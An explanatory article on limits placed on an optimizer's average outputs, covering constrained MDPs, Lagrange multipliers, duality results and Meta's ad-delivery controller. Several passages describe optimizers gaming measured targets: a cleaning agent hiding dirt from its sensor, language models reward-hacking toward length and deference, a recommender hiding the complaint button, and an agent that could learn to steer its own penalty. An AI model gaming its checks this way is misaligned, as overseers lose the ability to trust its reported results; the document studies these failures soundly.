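# Limits on the average outputs of a strong optimizer, and whether the optimizer works around them

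## What it means to put a limit on an optimizer's average output

When someone places a housing ad on Facebook or Instagram, Meta's ad system chooses which eligible people see it and favours those likely to click. The resulting audience can differ by sex or race from the people the advertiser asked for. Meta had to build a system to reduce these differences under its 2022 settlement of a lawsuit with the U.S. Department of Justice, according to the department's press release, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. For most housing ads, the audience's demographic mix has to match that of the people eligible to see the ad, within a set margin.

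This rule is an *aggregate constraint*, a limit on a statistic of many outputs, such as an average or a share. It applies to the whole collection of ad showings, so no single showing can break it. Engineers put similar limits on robots, industrial controllers and language models in training. In all these systems, a limit may change only the number that someone checks, rather than what the system does.

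### Optimizers, limits and measures

An *optimizer* is a system that searches for outputs that score high on some objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) adds that the search has to happen inside the system itself. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. By the same test, a trained image classifier is usually not an optimizer, but the learning algorithm that adjusted its weights is. A *strong* optimizer finds most of the options that score well, including some its designers never thought of. The *constraint layer* is whatever engineers add to the optimizer to enforce a limit.

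*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) gives an example of how aggregate limits differ from limits on each case. Suppose a language model should write only about sports and should mention a female character in half of its texts. If each text scores 1 when it is about sports and 0 when it is not, the average can reach 1.0 only if every text complies, so this requirement is a *per-case constraint* written as an average. The required average for female characters is 0.5, which doesn't determine which half of the texts must include them. The model could mention women in every second text on every sport, or in all its texts on gymnastics and none on football. Among all the ways to meet both averages, the paper's method chooses the one that departs least from the original model, whereas an optimizer pursuing a score chooses whichever scores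 best.

The *measured aggregate* is the figure that the constraint layer receives and acts on. The *underlying behaviour* is what the system does case by case, including whatever the figure leaves out. Meta's figure is based on impressions, each of which is one showing of an ad to one person. If men account for 40 percent of an apartment ad's impressions and the baseline is 50 percent, the gap is 10 percent, the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to close it. But Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that a second or third showing to the same man counts as much as a showing to a new one, so the gap can close without the ad reaching any more men. That would be *working around* the constraint, which means meeting the measured aggregate without the change in behaviour that the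 limit was for.

### Reward, cost and the limit d

Much of the research on such limits comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent might be a controller for an industrial process that must not overheat. At each step it reads the *state* of the plant (the temperature, say) and chooses an *action* (how far to open a valve). The plant then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The controller's *policy* gives the probability of each action in every state. The *reward* is a number for each step that grows with whatever the operators want more of, such as output. Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process, and the ordinary goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

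A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a second number for each step, the *cost*, and a limit d. In the plant, the cost could be 1 for every step above the maximum temperature and 0 for every other step. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the problem as follows, with π for the policy and r and c for the reward and cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$:

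$$\text{maximize}_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over all the runs the policy could produce. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, can give later steps less weight than earlier ones. The problem is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost is at most d.

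Cost is kept separate from reward so that no amount of reward can make up for an average cost above d. *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook (Bista, 2026), gives the example of an agent that instead loses 100 points of reward for a collision. The agent may still collide if it expects to gain more than that elsewhere.

An exercise in the same book shows how the limit changes the choice. One policy earns 90 and costs 12, another earns 70 and costs 5, and the limit on average cost is 8. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the first policy, which exceeds the limit. The second stays within it, but an agent can earn more by mixing the two. If it follows the first policy in three runs out of seven and the second in the other four, its average cost is exactly 8 and its average reward is about 78.6, although each run of the first policy still costs 12. Kushwaha and colleagues trace the general result,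 that the best policy under such limits may have to randomize, to Eitan Altman's 1999 work.

A constrained Markov decision process limits an average, so it gives a statistical guarantee and does not forbid individual violations. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains this with the example of a plant that has a maximum temperature. If the limit d is 2 overheated steps per run, without discounting, a plant that overheats for two steps in every run complies, and so does a plant that overheats for twenty steps in every tenth run and none in the others.

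When a single violation can do the damage, engineers need a limit that holds at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque on a robot's joints, which can ruin the hardware if it goes too high even once. A third kind of limit caps the probability of leaving a safe region. According to *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an *expected constraint*, the limit on average cost, can imply such a probability limit if the cost is chosen suitably, but the two are not equivalent.

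Limits on an expected value are still the standard form in reinforcement learning and the most common form in constrained fine-tuning of language models. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) warn that a fine-tuned model can satisfy such a limit on average and still violate it badly on inputs that are rare in the training data or hard to learn.

### Three places to attach a limit

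Engineers can build the limit into training, usually with a *multiplier*, λ. Training subtracts λ times the quantity being limited from the reward, raises λ while that quantity's average is above d, and lowers λ while the average is below d. Hounie and colleagues list safety, response length and robustness to adversarial attacks among the requirements that researchers have imposed on language models through constrained training.

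In this arrangement the optimizer adapts completely to the layer. The penalty is part of the score that the search maximizes, so training reinforces whatever lowers the measured quantity with little loss of reward, whether or not the engineers intended it. The adaptation stops when training does. As Hubinger and colleagues note, the output of a finished model no longer depends on the objective that shaped it. If the mix of cases changes after deployment, the average can therefore drift past d without the multiplier correcting it.

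A limit can also act while the system runs. A *feedback controller* measures the aggregate at intervals and corrects the next outputs accordingly, much as a thermostat does. Meta's controller adjusts bids in the ad auction. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), if an ad reaches too many men, the controller slows delivery to men, speeds up delivery to women, or does both. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, the engineers who built it, describe its feedback as delayed, aggregated and noisy in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained the controller's policy in advance on simulated auctions, then kept it fixed. Other run-time layers act on single outputs. A *shield*, for example, blocks or alters an unsafe action before a robot carries it out.

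Whether the optimizer adapts to a run-time layer depends on whether the layer was present during training. Bista describes how this works for safety filters. If engineers add the filter only at deployment, the policy keeps proposing the same unsafe actions and the filter keeps correcting them. If the filter is active during training, exploration is safer, but the policy may come to rely on the filter because it prevents unsafe proposals from doing harm. Engineers can avoid this by including the corrections in the training signal, so that the policy learns to propose acceptable actions unaided. As a rough check, if the share of actions the filter changes does not fall during training, the policy is probably relying on the filter.

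The third option is to leave the optimizer alone and correct its finished outputs. Re-ranking reorders a list of candidates until the top of the list has the required mix. Re-thresholding moves a cutoff. For example, a bank could accept a slightly lower score from one group of loan applicants so that approval rates are equal. The model behind the scores is frozen, so it cannot learn to get round the correction. But if the corrected outcomes go into the training data for the next version, the correction becomes part of training again, with a long delay.

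Post-processing and run-time control overlap. Timmaraju and colleagues class Meta's controller as post-processing because it re-ranks ads. But it also reacts to its own measured results, so it belongs with the feedback controllers when we ask which parts of a system can adapt to which others.

Freezing the optimizer stops it from learning to work around a limit, but it can leave other workarounds in place. Repeat showings to the same people shrink Meta's measured gap even if nothing in the system is still learning. A network with fixed weights can also still search at run time. Hubinger and colleagues describe neural networks that compare possible plans and pick the ones that score well. If such a network's inputs included the current state of the controller, its outputs could shift in response without further training.

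### Three questions about whether a limit works

A limit can succeed in one sense and fail in another, so it helps to check separately whether the system reaches its target, whether it gets there steadily, and whether the intended behaviour changed.

To check whether the target is met, we compare the average cost with d, or the share of ads within the margin with the agreed share. To check whether the result is steady, we need measurements over time. Multipliers and feedback controllers both react to past measurements, so the measured aggregate can *overshoot* its target and then *oscillate* around it. For example, a cost that alternates between 4 and 12 averages 8, so it meets a limit of 8 over the long run but exceeds it half the time. Bista writes that a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets violations continue, while one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overly conservative.

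It is harder to establish whether behaviour changed as intended, because the constraint layer's own records can't show this. Bista's list of measures for evaluating safe agents includes the average cost, the rate and worst size of violations, the excess cost that builds up during training, and how often a filter steps in. All of these come from the cost signal or the filter's log, so they miss anything the cost leaves out, and the intended result has to be measured separately.

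Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, used a simulated cleaning robot whose sensor could not tell removed dirt from covered dirt. An agent trained with a penalty for hiding dirt or failing to deliver it and an agent trained without the penalty both ended with a sensor score of 23, but only the penalized agent had put any dirt in the bin (two units). The sensor score was the robot's reward, not a limit, but the measurement that a constraint layer acts on can fail to register the same kind of difference.

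The unpenalized agent learned to hide dirt without being told to. Covering dirt takes one action and delivering it takes a chain of them, so random exploration finds covering far sooner, and the sensor's score did not reward delivery more than covering. The behavior can be explained without assuming that the agent, a network with two hidden layers, wanted to deceive. "Working around" describes this kind of result and implies nothing about motive.

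An organisation, like a learning system, can exploit the slack, in its case by choosing where to switch the layer on. The targets in the Meta settlement count each ad equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Imana and colleagues argue that the terms would therefore let a company meet the targets by applying the controller only to small advertisers. They do not show that Meta did this, and the U.S. Department of Justice said that the system would operate on all housing ads. A better cost signal can help when a learning system exploits the slack, but it doesn't stop a company from leaving out its largest advertisers. Preventing that calls for different terms or for someone outside the company who can check.

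## What the mathematics of constraints guarantees

Researchers have proved that if the cost signal captures all the harm, the limit applies to every case, and the agent has plenty of data, penalizing cost achieves the highest reward possible within the limit.

### The limit as a price

Let R(π) be the average total reward of a policy π and C(π) its average total cost. The standard method combines them in one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

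$$L(\pi,\lambda) = R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier λ is the amount a policy loses for each unit of the constrained quantity c above the limit, and gains for each unit below it. When λ is fixed, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step, so engineers can solve it with any existing algorithm.

Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches at the price λ. For a policy that stays within the limit, L is at least as high as the reward, so g(λ) is at least as high as the best reward available within the limit. Every price therefore gives a ceiling on that reward, and the *dual problem* is to find the price with the lowest ceiling. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, point out that this search is manageable even when the original problem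 is not, because g is always convex (bowl-shaped) and takes only one price per limit, however many parameters the policy has.

In practice, training alternates between learning a policy π_k for the current price and adjusting the price, with a step size η:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(C(\pi_k) - d)\}$$

A policy π* and a price λ* solve the constrained problem if they meet four conditions:

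- π* scores at least as high as any other policy at the price λ*, so L(π, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ*) for every π.
- The policy respects the limit: C(π*) ≤ d.
- The price is not negative: λ* ≥ 0.
- Either the policy uses the whole allowance or the price is zero: λ*(C(π*) − d) = 0.

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) gives the last three under their usual names, primal feasibility, dual feasibility and complementary slackness. It takes one line to see why the four conditions suffice. For any compliant policy π,

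$$R(\pi) \;\le\; L(\pi,\lambda^*) \;\le\; L(\pi^*,\lambda^*) \;=\; R(\pi^*)$$

so no compliant policy earns more than π*.

### Three policies and a limit of 25

An agent can follow a cautious, a moderate or a reckless policy, and its average cost per episode (one complete run) may not exceed 25. For simplicity, each policy's reward and cost don't vary between episodes. The last three columns show L at three prices.

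| Policy | Reward | Cost | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 | 12.5 | 15 | 17.5 |
| Moderate | 14 | 25 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Reckless | 20 | 50 | 17.5 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Half cautious, half reckless | 15 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Moderate complies with the limit and earns more than cautious. But an agent that tosses a coin before each episode to choose between cautious and reckless earns an average of 15, compared with 14 for moderate, at the same average cost. Reckless gains 10 units of reward over cautious for 50 units of extra cost, or 0.2 per unit, whereas moderate gains only 0.16 per unit. The optimum therefore uses the whole cost allowance on reckless episodes, which make up half of the total.

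The right multiplier is 0.2, where g reaches its minimum of 15. The best single policy is reckless just below that value and cautious just above it. Moderate is not the best policy at any multiplier. The multiplier also gives the reward gained per unit increase in the limit. If the limit rose from 25 to 26, the agent could be reckless in 52 percent of episodes, and its average reward would rise by 0.2 to 15.2.

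*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound on λ*. If some policy stays under the limit by a margin ξ, then λ* is at most the reward that this policy gives up, divided by ξ. Cautious gives up 5 and has a margin of 25, so the bound here is 0.2, which equals the true λ*. λ* can become very large only where even the safest policies barely comply with the limit.

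As with any constraint on an expected value, the guarantee covers only the average. In the optimal solution, half the episodes have a cost of 0 and the other half have a cost of 50, twice the limit of 25. Better training would not change this, because it is the correct solution to the problem as posed.

The example also shows that knowing the right Lagrange multiplier may not be enough to find the right policy. At a multiplier of 0.2, the cautious policy, the reckless policy and every mixture of the two score 15, so an agent that maximizes L could choose the purely reckless policy and still have the best possible score. Ding and colleagues use "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one can fix the multiplier, even at its optimal value, and then treat the problem as ordinary reinforcement learning.

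*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move with equal probability, every strategy does equally well on average, but only the equal mixture remains safe if the opponent adapts. Similarly, only the half-and-half mixture keeps the price constant. If the agent were reckless in 60 percent of episodes, its average cost would be 30 and the price would rise.

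Ties of this kind arise in ordinary tasks. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. The agent can solve this by choosing with equal probability between the two moves available in each place. But no pair of Lagrange multipliers, one for each region's time requirement, singles out that solution. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to the middle as often as it can. If one is above 1 and higher than the other, the best policy stays in the corresponding region forever. If both equal 1, every policy is equally good.

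### Why the price loses nothing

In the three-policy example, the lowest ceiling and the best compliant reward are both 15, so the difference between them, called the *duality gap*, is zero. It is zero only because the agent can mix policies across episodes. If the agent had to use the same one of the three policies in every episode, its best compliant reward would be 14 and the gap would be 1.

Paternain and colleagues proved that constrained reinforcement learning has a zero duality gap under two assumptions. Rewards and costs per step must stay within fixed bounds, and at least one policy must keep its average cost strictly below the limit. The second assumption is called *Slater's condition*. Ding and colleagues note that engineers can test it by solving an unconstrained problem whose only objective is the constrained quantity.

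The result was not obvious, because guarantees of this kind normally require a convex problem, and this one isn't convex in the policy. Averaging the action probabilities of two good policies can produce a bad one. Suppose a maze has two junctions in a row, and the agent gets out by turning left twice or right twice. "Always left" and "always right" both succeed every time, but a policy that averages them is equally likely to turn left or right at each junction, so it gets out only half the time.

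The proof avoids this difficulty by describing each policy through its *occupation measure*, which records how often the agent is in each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. Average reward is then the sum, over all states and actions, of each pair's frequency times its reward, and average cost is calculated the same way. Any weighted average of two achievable sets of frequencies is also achievable, for instance by picking one of the two policies at random at the start and following it throughout. In terms of these frequencies, the problem is a linear program, with a linear objective and linear limits over a convex set.

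Let P(d) be the best reward achievable under the limit d. Because frequencies can be mixed, P is concave, meaning that it never falls below the straight line between any two of its points. In the three-policy example, P rises in a straight line from 10 at a limit of 0 to 20 at a limit of 50. Without mixing, it would be flat except for jumps at 25 and 50. By the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, concavity and Slater's condition together imply that the duality gap is zero.

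The agent can achieve the optimal mixture without remembering a coin toss. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows how to turn any set of frequencies into one memoryless policy, in which the agent takes each action with probability proportional to its frequency in that state. In the maze, the agent turns left or right with equal probability at the first junction, and at the second it repeats whichever turn brought it there.

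Randomizing has drawbacks. According to the same post, a website that chooses at random what to show visitors will face questions about accountability and reproducibility. But the best policy that doesn't randomize may earn far less, and even determining whether any such policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in all large cases.

### What a limited network loses

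The theorem concerns all possible policies, while a neural network can represent only some. Paternain and colleagues measure the shortfall by a number ε. For every policy, the network must have some setting whose action probabilities differ from that policy's by at most ε in total, in every state. With one limit, the loss of optimal value is then at most

$$\big(B_r + \lambda_\epsilon B_c\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

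where B_r and B_c are bounds on the reward and cost of a single step and λ_ε is the optimal price for a slightly stricter limit. The loss shrinks in proportion to ε, but a long horizon magnifies it: with a discount factor γ of 0.99, the last fraction is 100 times ε.

The team tested this on a simulated agent that could reach its goal over a short, unsafe bridge or by a longer route over a safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 percent probability. When they computed the best policy exactly for each penalty weight, the gap effectively vanished. When the agent took only one learning step per change in the weight, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. When they made the agent treat groups of neighbouring squares as one, the gap grew, and with the coarsest grouping the agent found no successful policy.

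The proof for the alternating method also requires the learning algorithm to come within a fixed distance of the best policy for every penalty weight. Strong optimizers meet both requirements more easily because they search better and can use richer networks. So as long as the cost function is correct, strength helps an agent satisfy the limit while losing less reward.

But real networks often fall short of the ideal. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that policy networks usually output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network may be unable to represent a distribution that allows far left and far right but nothing in between, and a good mixture can have that shape.

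### The average policy and the last one

A zero gap means that the right price gives the right value, but training can still end with the wrong policy. In the three-policy example, suppose the price starts at 0.05 and the step size is 0.004, so that each update moves the price by 0.1. The agent is reckless at 0.05 and 0.15, so the price rises to 0.25. There the agent becomes cautious, the price falls back to 0.15, and it keeps alternating between these two values. Over many rounds the agent is reckless half the time, with an average cost of 25 and an average reward of 15, which matches the theory. But whenever training stops, the last policy is either reckless, with a cost of twice the limit, or cautious, with a reward of only 10.

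The usual proofs deal with this by giving a guarantee for the mixture of all policies produced along the way. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, explain why hardly anyone deploys that mixture. It requires storing every intermediate policy, and the limit holds only on average over the random draw of a policy, so any single policy may violate it badly. A company that draws a new policy for each episode gets the promised average across its own operations. If it draws once and installs the result on every machine, there is an even chance in this example that all of them run recklessly.

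Ding and colleagues add that a good average can hide these swings, which also occur in benchmark training runs. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* simulated a problem with one state and two actions to show how the result depends on the relative update speeds of the policy and the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the constraint. When the multiplier changed slowly and the policy quickly, as is usual in the literature, the multiplier settled but the policy kept swinging between its extremes. With the speeds reversed, the policy settled, though slowly and after oscillations.

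Researchers make the last policy trustworthy by changing the objective slightly so that ties disappear. Lu and colleagues reward the agent for *entropy*, the randomness of its choices. Suppose the agent in the example receives a bonus of 0.5 times the entropy of its choice among the three policies. At the price of 0.2, the agent now has a single best mix, which uses the cautious and reckless policies about 47 percent of the time each and the moderate policy about 6 percent. The average cost is still 25, and the reward falls only from 15 to about 14.9.

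Ding and colleagues proved in 2023 that methods which update the policy and the weight on the constraint (the Lagrange multiplier) together, at the same speed, can bring the last policy to the optimum at a known rate. If training uses a somewhat stricter limit, the last policy can satisfy the real one exactly. Lu and colleagues later proved faster rates under weaker assumptions. Halving the error takes about eleven times as many policy updates with their single-loop method, compared with about a thousand times as many for an earlier method with similarly weak assumptions. Their proofs cover problems with finitely many states and a simple class of "log-linear" policies, so they don't extend to the deep networks that most engineers use.

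### Keeping the price running after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let λ keep changing during use instead of looking for one final policy. They make λ part of the state that the policy takes as input. During training, the agent trains with many values of λ and learns the best behaviour for each. During use, the policy stays fixed, but a simple program measures the constrained quantity at regular intervals and updates λ by the usual rule. In the three-policy example, such an agent would learn both cautious and reckless behaviour and would alternate between them as λ crossed 0.2.

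The multiplier on the requirement then records how far the agent has fallen behind, and when the shortfall grows large enough, the agent's behaviour switches. The researchers proved that the long-run average along the agent's actual path meets the requirement with probability one, and that the reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. This guarantee is stronger than a limit on the expected value, which can hold even when some runs violate the requirement, if other runs offset them. A run can still violate the limit for any stretch, provided that later stretches make up for it.

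In a simulation with four regions that required 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the agent's time, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement. Giving the policy the Lagrange multiplier as an input also removes a delay. An ordinary method has to relearn its behaviour after every switch, and violations build up while it does. On the two-region task, relearning took about 8,000 episodes after the multiplier crossed its threshold.

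In effect, this method turns a training penalty into a feedback controller, so it needs a reliable measurement of the constrained quantity for as long as the system runs. The agent trains without the update rule, so training doesn't reward it for steering the penalty's weight. An agent trained with the rule active could in principle learn to steer it.

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends the idea to groups of agents that share information with their neighbours. It proves that violations shrink with smaller updates to the Lagrange multiplier, more rounds of communication and more expressive policies. Other designs track how much of the constraint's allowance a run has used, instead of a multiplier. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier version that aims to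 make practically every run comply by imposing an infinite penalty once the allowance runs out. The paper's own method uses a bounded penalty, which makes it possible to prove limits on both lost reward and total violation.

### Where the proofs stop

The zero-gap theorem treats C(π) as a known number, but engineers have to estimate it from a limited number of episodes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) finds that if they can tolerate small violations, learning with a limit takes about as much data as learning without one. If they can't, the data required in that analysis grows by a factor of about (H/ζ)², where H is the number of steps per episode and ζ is the margin by which the safest policy clears the limit. For a margin of a tenth of the episode length, that factor is a hundred. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves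 a matching lower bound for the discounted problem, so a better algorithm cannot remove the dependence on the margin.

Rare harms make the estimate even harder. If a serious accident happens once in 10,000 episodes on average, a test of 1,000 episodes will contain no accident about nine times out of ten, and the estimated harm will then be zero.

The theorem also assumes the environment stays the same. In an example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, an agent's average score on a constrained measure must not fall below zero. Each episode starts on the left or on the right, and starting on the right scores +1. From the left, the agent can stay and score 0, or move right, which earns reward but scores −1. If three quarters of episodes start on the left, the best policy moves right in a third of those episodes, and the average score is exactly zero. If the share of left starts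 later rises to 90 percent, the same policy averages −0.2, which violates the limit.

One response is to require the agent to meet the constraint in every environment in some plausible range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the duality gap can then be greater than zero. In its counterexample, the agent earns reward in one state but must also spend enough time in another, and the chance that it moves between them is uncertain. The worst case for the reward is a high chance of moving, while the worst case for the time requirement is a low one. Because these are different environments, no single set of visit frequencies describes both, and the linear argument fails. Methods based on Lagrange multipliers may still work in such problems, but the zero-gap theorem no longer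 supports them.

Ma and colleagues also compared two methods that don't use Lagrange multipliers. They trained the agent on a grid where it never slipped, then tested it with random slips. The method that ignored slipping learned the shortest path, which runs close to the obstacles. Their own method, which plans for the worst case, learned a longer, safer path.

If engineers can bound the error in their model, they can lower the limit to compensate. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) does this for agents that see only part of the state and rely on recent history. When the limit is lowered by the largest error that the short history can cause, every policy that meets the lowered limit in the simplified model also meets the original limit in the real system. This caution reduces the achievable reward. In the three-policy example,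 each unit taken off the limit gives up 0.2 units of reward, so lowering it from 25 to 20 would give up 5 × 0.2 = 1 unit.

A wrongly measured cost is harder to guard against, because every theorem here applies to the signal the agent receives, whatever it leaves out. Some of the error can come from learning itself. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) explains that cost estimates contain random errors and training moves the policy towards low estimates, so the policy tends to favour states whose cost has been underestimated. Dangerous states with high rewards can then look safe and attract the agent.

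Suppose the signal in the three-policy example records the cost of a reckless episode as 30 when it is really 50. The Lagrange multiplier settles at one third, and the agent is reckless in five episodes out of six. The measured average is exactly 25 and all four optimality conditions hold, but the true average is almost 42. More training won't correct this, because the multiplier doesn't change while the measured average equals the limit of 25.

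## How a target can be met without the intended change

If the cost signal records 30 for an episode whose true cost is 50, training settles on the wrong policy. A limit can also fail when every recorded number is right, because many policies produce the same average and only some of them make the change the limit was meant to bring about.

Let B(π) be the effect the designers wanted, such as fewer injuries. The optimizer searches the policies that meet the limit C(π) ≤ d and returns the one with the highest reward R(π). B appears in neither the limit nor the reward. If one compliant policy has a reward of 100 and prevents the injuries, and another has a reward of 101 and doesn't, the optimizer returns the second. The intended effect is safe only if achieving it doesn't reduce the reward or if no policy can comply without it. A weak optimizer may never find the second policy, so it may prevent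 the injuries by luck.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pressure in language-model training. When developers compress many preferences into one score, the score mostly rewards features that are easy to measure, such as length or deferential formatting. Producing those features is easier than reasoning better, so training shifts the model towards them.

### The smallest change that meets an average

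The text-control method of Khalifa and colleagues meets a target average while changing the original model as little as possible. It does not maximize a reward, but it too leaves most behaviour unchanged, and the exact amount can be calculated.

Let a(x) be the probability that the original model writes the text x, and p(x) the probability under the new model. The usual measure of how far p departs from a is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

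$$D(p\,\|\,a) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{a(x)}$$

Let φ(x) be 1 if a text has some feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let μ, between 0 and 1, be the target share of texts with the feature. We want the smallest divergence for which the average of φ is μ and the probabilities sum to 1. Attaching a multiplier to each requirement (λ and ν) and setting the derivative for each p(x) to zero gives

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{a(x)} + 1 - \lambda\varphi(x) - \nu = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(x) = \frac{a(x)\,e^{\lambda\varphi(x)}}{Z}$$

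where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Every text with the feature has its probability multiplied by the same factor, e^λ/Z, and every text without it by 1/Z. Within each group the common factor cancels:

$$p(x \mid \varphi) = a(x \mid \varphi)$$

The new model writes more texts of one kind and fewer of the other, but each kind reads exactly as it did before.

Suppose 20 percent of the scientists' biographies a model writes are about women, and the target is 50 percent. Setting e^λ to 4 gives Z = 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 = 1.6. Each biography of a woman becomes 4/1.6 = 2.5 times as likely, and each biography of a man 1/1.6 = 0.625 times as likely. If 60 percent of the women's biographies dwell on family life, compared with 15 percent of the men's, the reweighting changes neither percentage. But women's biographies that dwell on family life rise from 12 to 30 percent of the total, so readers see the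 stereotype more often.

Removing the stereotype would take a larger departure from the original model. Khalifa and colleagues use the known identity D(c‖a) = D(p‖a) + D(c‖p), where a is the original model, p is the least-change solution, and c is any other distribution that meets the target. In the example, more than doubling the share of women's biographies requires a divergence of 0.22. Reducing family life in those biographies to the men's 15 percent would add another 0.22, so the least-change solution doesn't reduce it.

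Reward-based fine-tuning can have the same result. If training maximizes the average of φ minus β times the divergence, the best distribution is proportional to a(x)exp(φ(x)/β), which again leaves relative probabilities unchanged within each group of outputs that share a value of φ. *disco* (2023), a toolkit for this kind of control, finds λ with much the same update rule that constrained reinforcement learning uses for its multiplier.

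Khalifa and colleagues tried the approach on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. They reweighted samples from it to find λ, then trained a new model to imitate the reweighted distribution. Biographies of women rose from 7.4 to 36.7 percent, against a target of 50. In a run that also aimed for every biography to be about a scientist, 74.7 percent were about scientists and 28.8 percent were about women. The formula for p meets its targets almost exactly, so most of the shortfall comes from the imitation step. The team's main metrics cover the target features, the distance from GPT-2 and repetition across samples, but not how the women's biographies differ from the men's.

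The same experiments show what can happen when training gives a score more weight than closeness to GPT-2. A model trained to score well for producing very positive text, with a mild penalty for departing from GPT-2, produced the same sentence 4,418 times in 10,000 samples. The sentence thanked readers for supporting journalism, and it satisfied the classifier.

Commercial models show a pattern much like the one the formula predicts. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for stories about people in 106 occupations, with 75 stories per occupation from each model. Women were heavily over-represented. Across the models, they made up at least 80 percent of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only 5. Yet in all ten models, the ranking of occupations by share of men matched human stereotypes more closely than it matched U.S. labour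 statistics. Multiplying the odds of a female character by the same factor in every occupation would raise the share of women without changing the ranking. With a factor of 4, an occupation with 10 percent women would go to 31 percent, and one with 60 percent would go to 86 percent.

That doesn't establish how the pattern arose. Chen and colleagues suspect alignment training, partly because 82 percent of the older GPT-2 XL's stories had male protagonists. But the models differ in many other ways, and the developers may never have set a target share.

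### Five routes to the same number

An optimizer that pursues a reward has more options than the least-change method, because it can also change what happens within each group. It has at least five ways to meet a target for a measured aggregate without making the intended change.

- It can offset bad cases with good ones. A chatbot may give unsafe answers to at most 2 percent of questions. If it gives none on the common 95 percent and unsafe answers to 40 percent of the rare remainder, the average is exactly 2 percent. Fairness limits leave similar room when they cover broad groups but not the subgroups inside them.
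- It can move the harm to a quantity nobody measures. A warehouse robot must cut its collisions with shelves from 6 a day to 2. It takes a new route, hits carts 6 times a day where it used to hit them once, and total collisions rise from 7 to 8.
- It can use an exemption. A model's answers may average at most 200 words, not counting tables. It moves 150 words of a 350-word answer into a table, and the reader still has 350 words to read.
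- It can *level down*, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off with no gain for the other. A speech recognizer gets 95 percent of words right for one accent and 85 percent for another, and the gap may be at most 2 points. If it can't improve on the second accent, it complies by dropping to 87 percent on the first. An ad system could level down in the same way.
- It can influence the measurement. A recommender must halve user complaints from 6 per thousand views to 3. A page layout that makes the complaint button harder to find achieves this with the same recommendations.

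Which route the optimizer takes depends on how much each one reduces reward. For instance, if the speech recognizer's objective counts accuracy and its accuracy on the second accent can be improved, optimization would favor improving it.

### Goodhart's law and the strength of the search

Economists call the wider problem Goodhart's law. In Charles Goodhart's original version, a pattern found in past data is likely to break down once someone uses it to control the outcome. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law.

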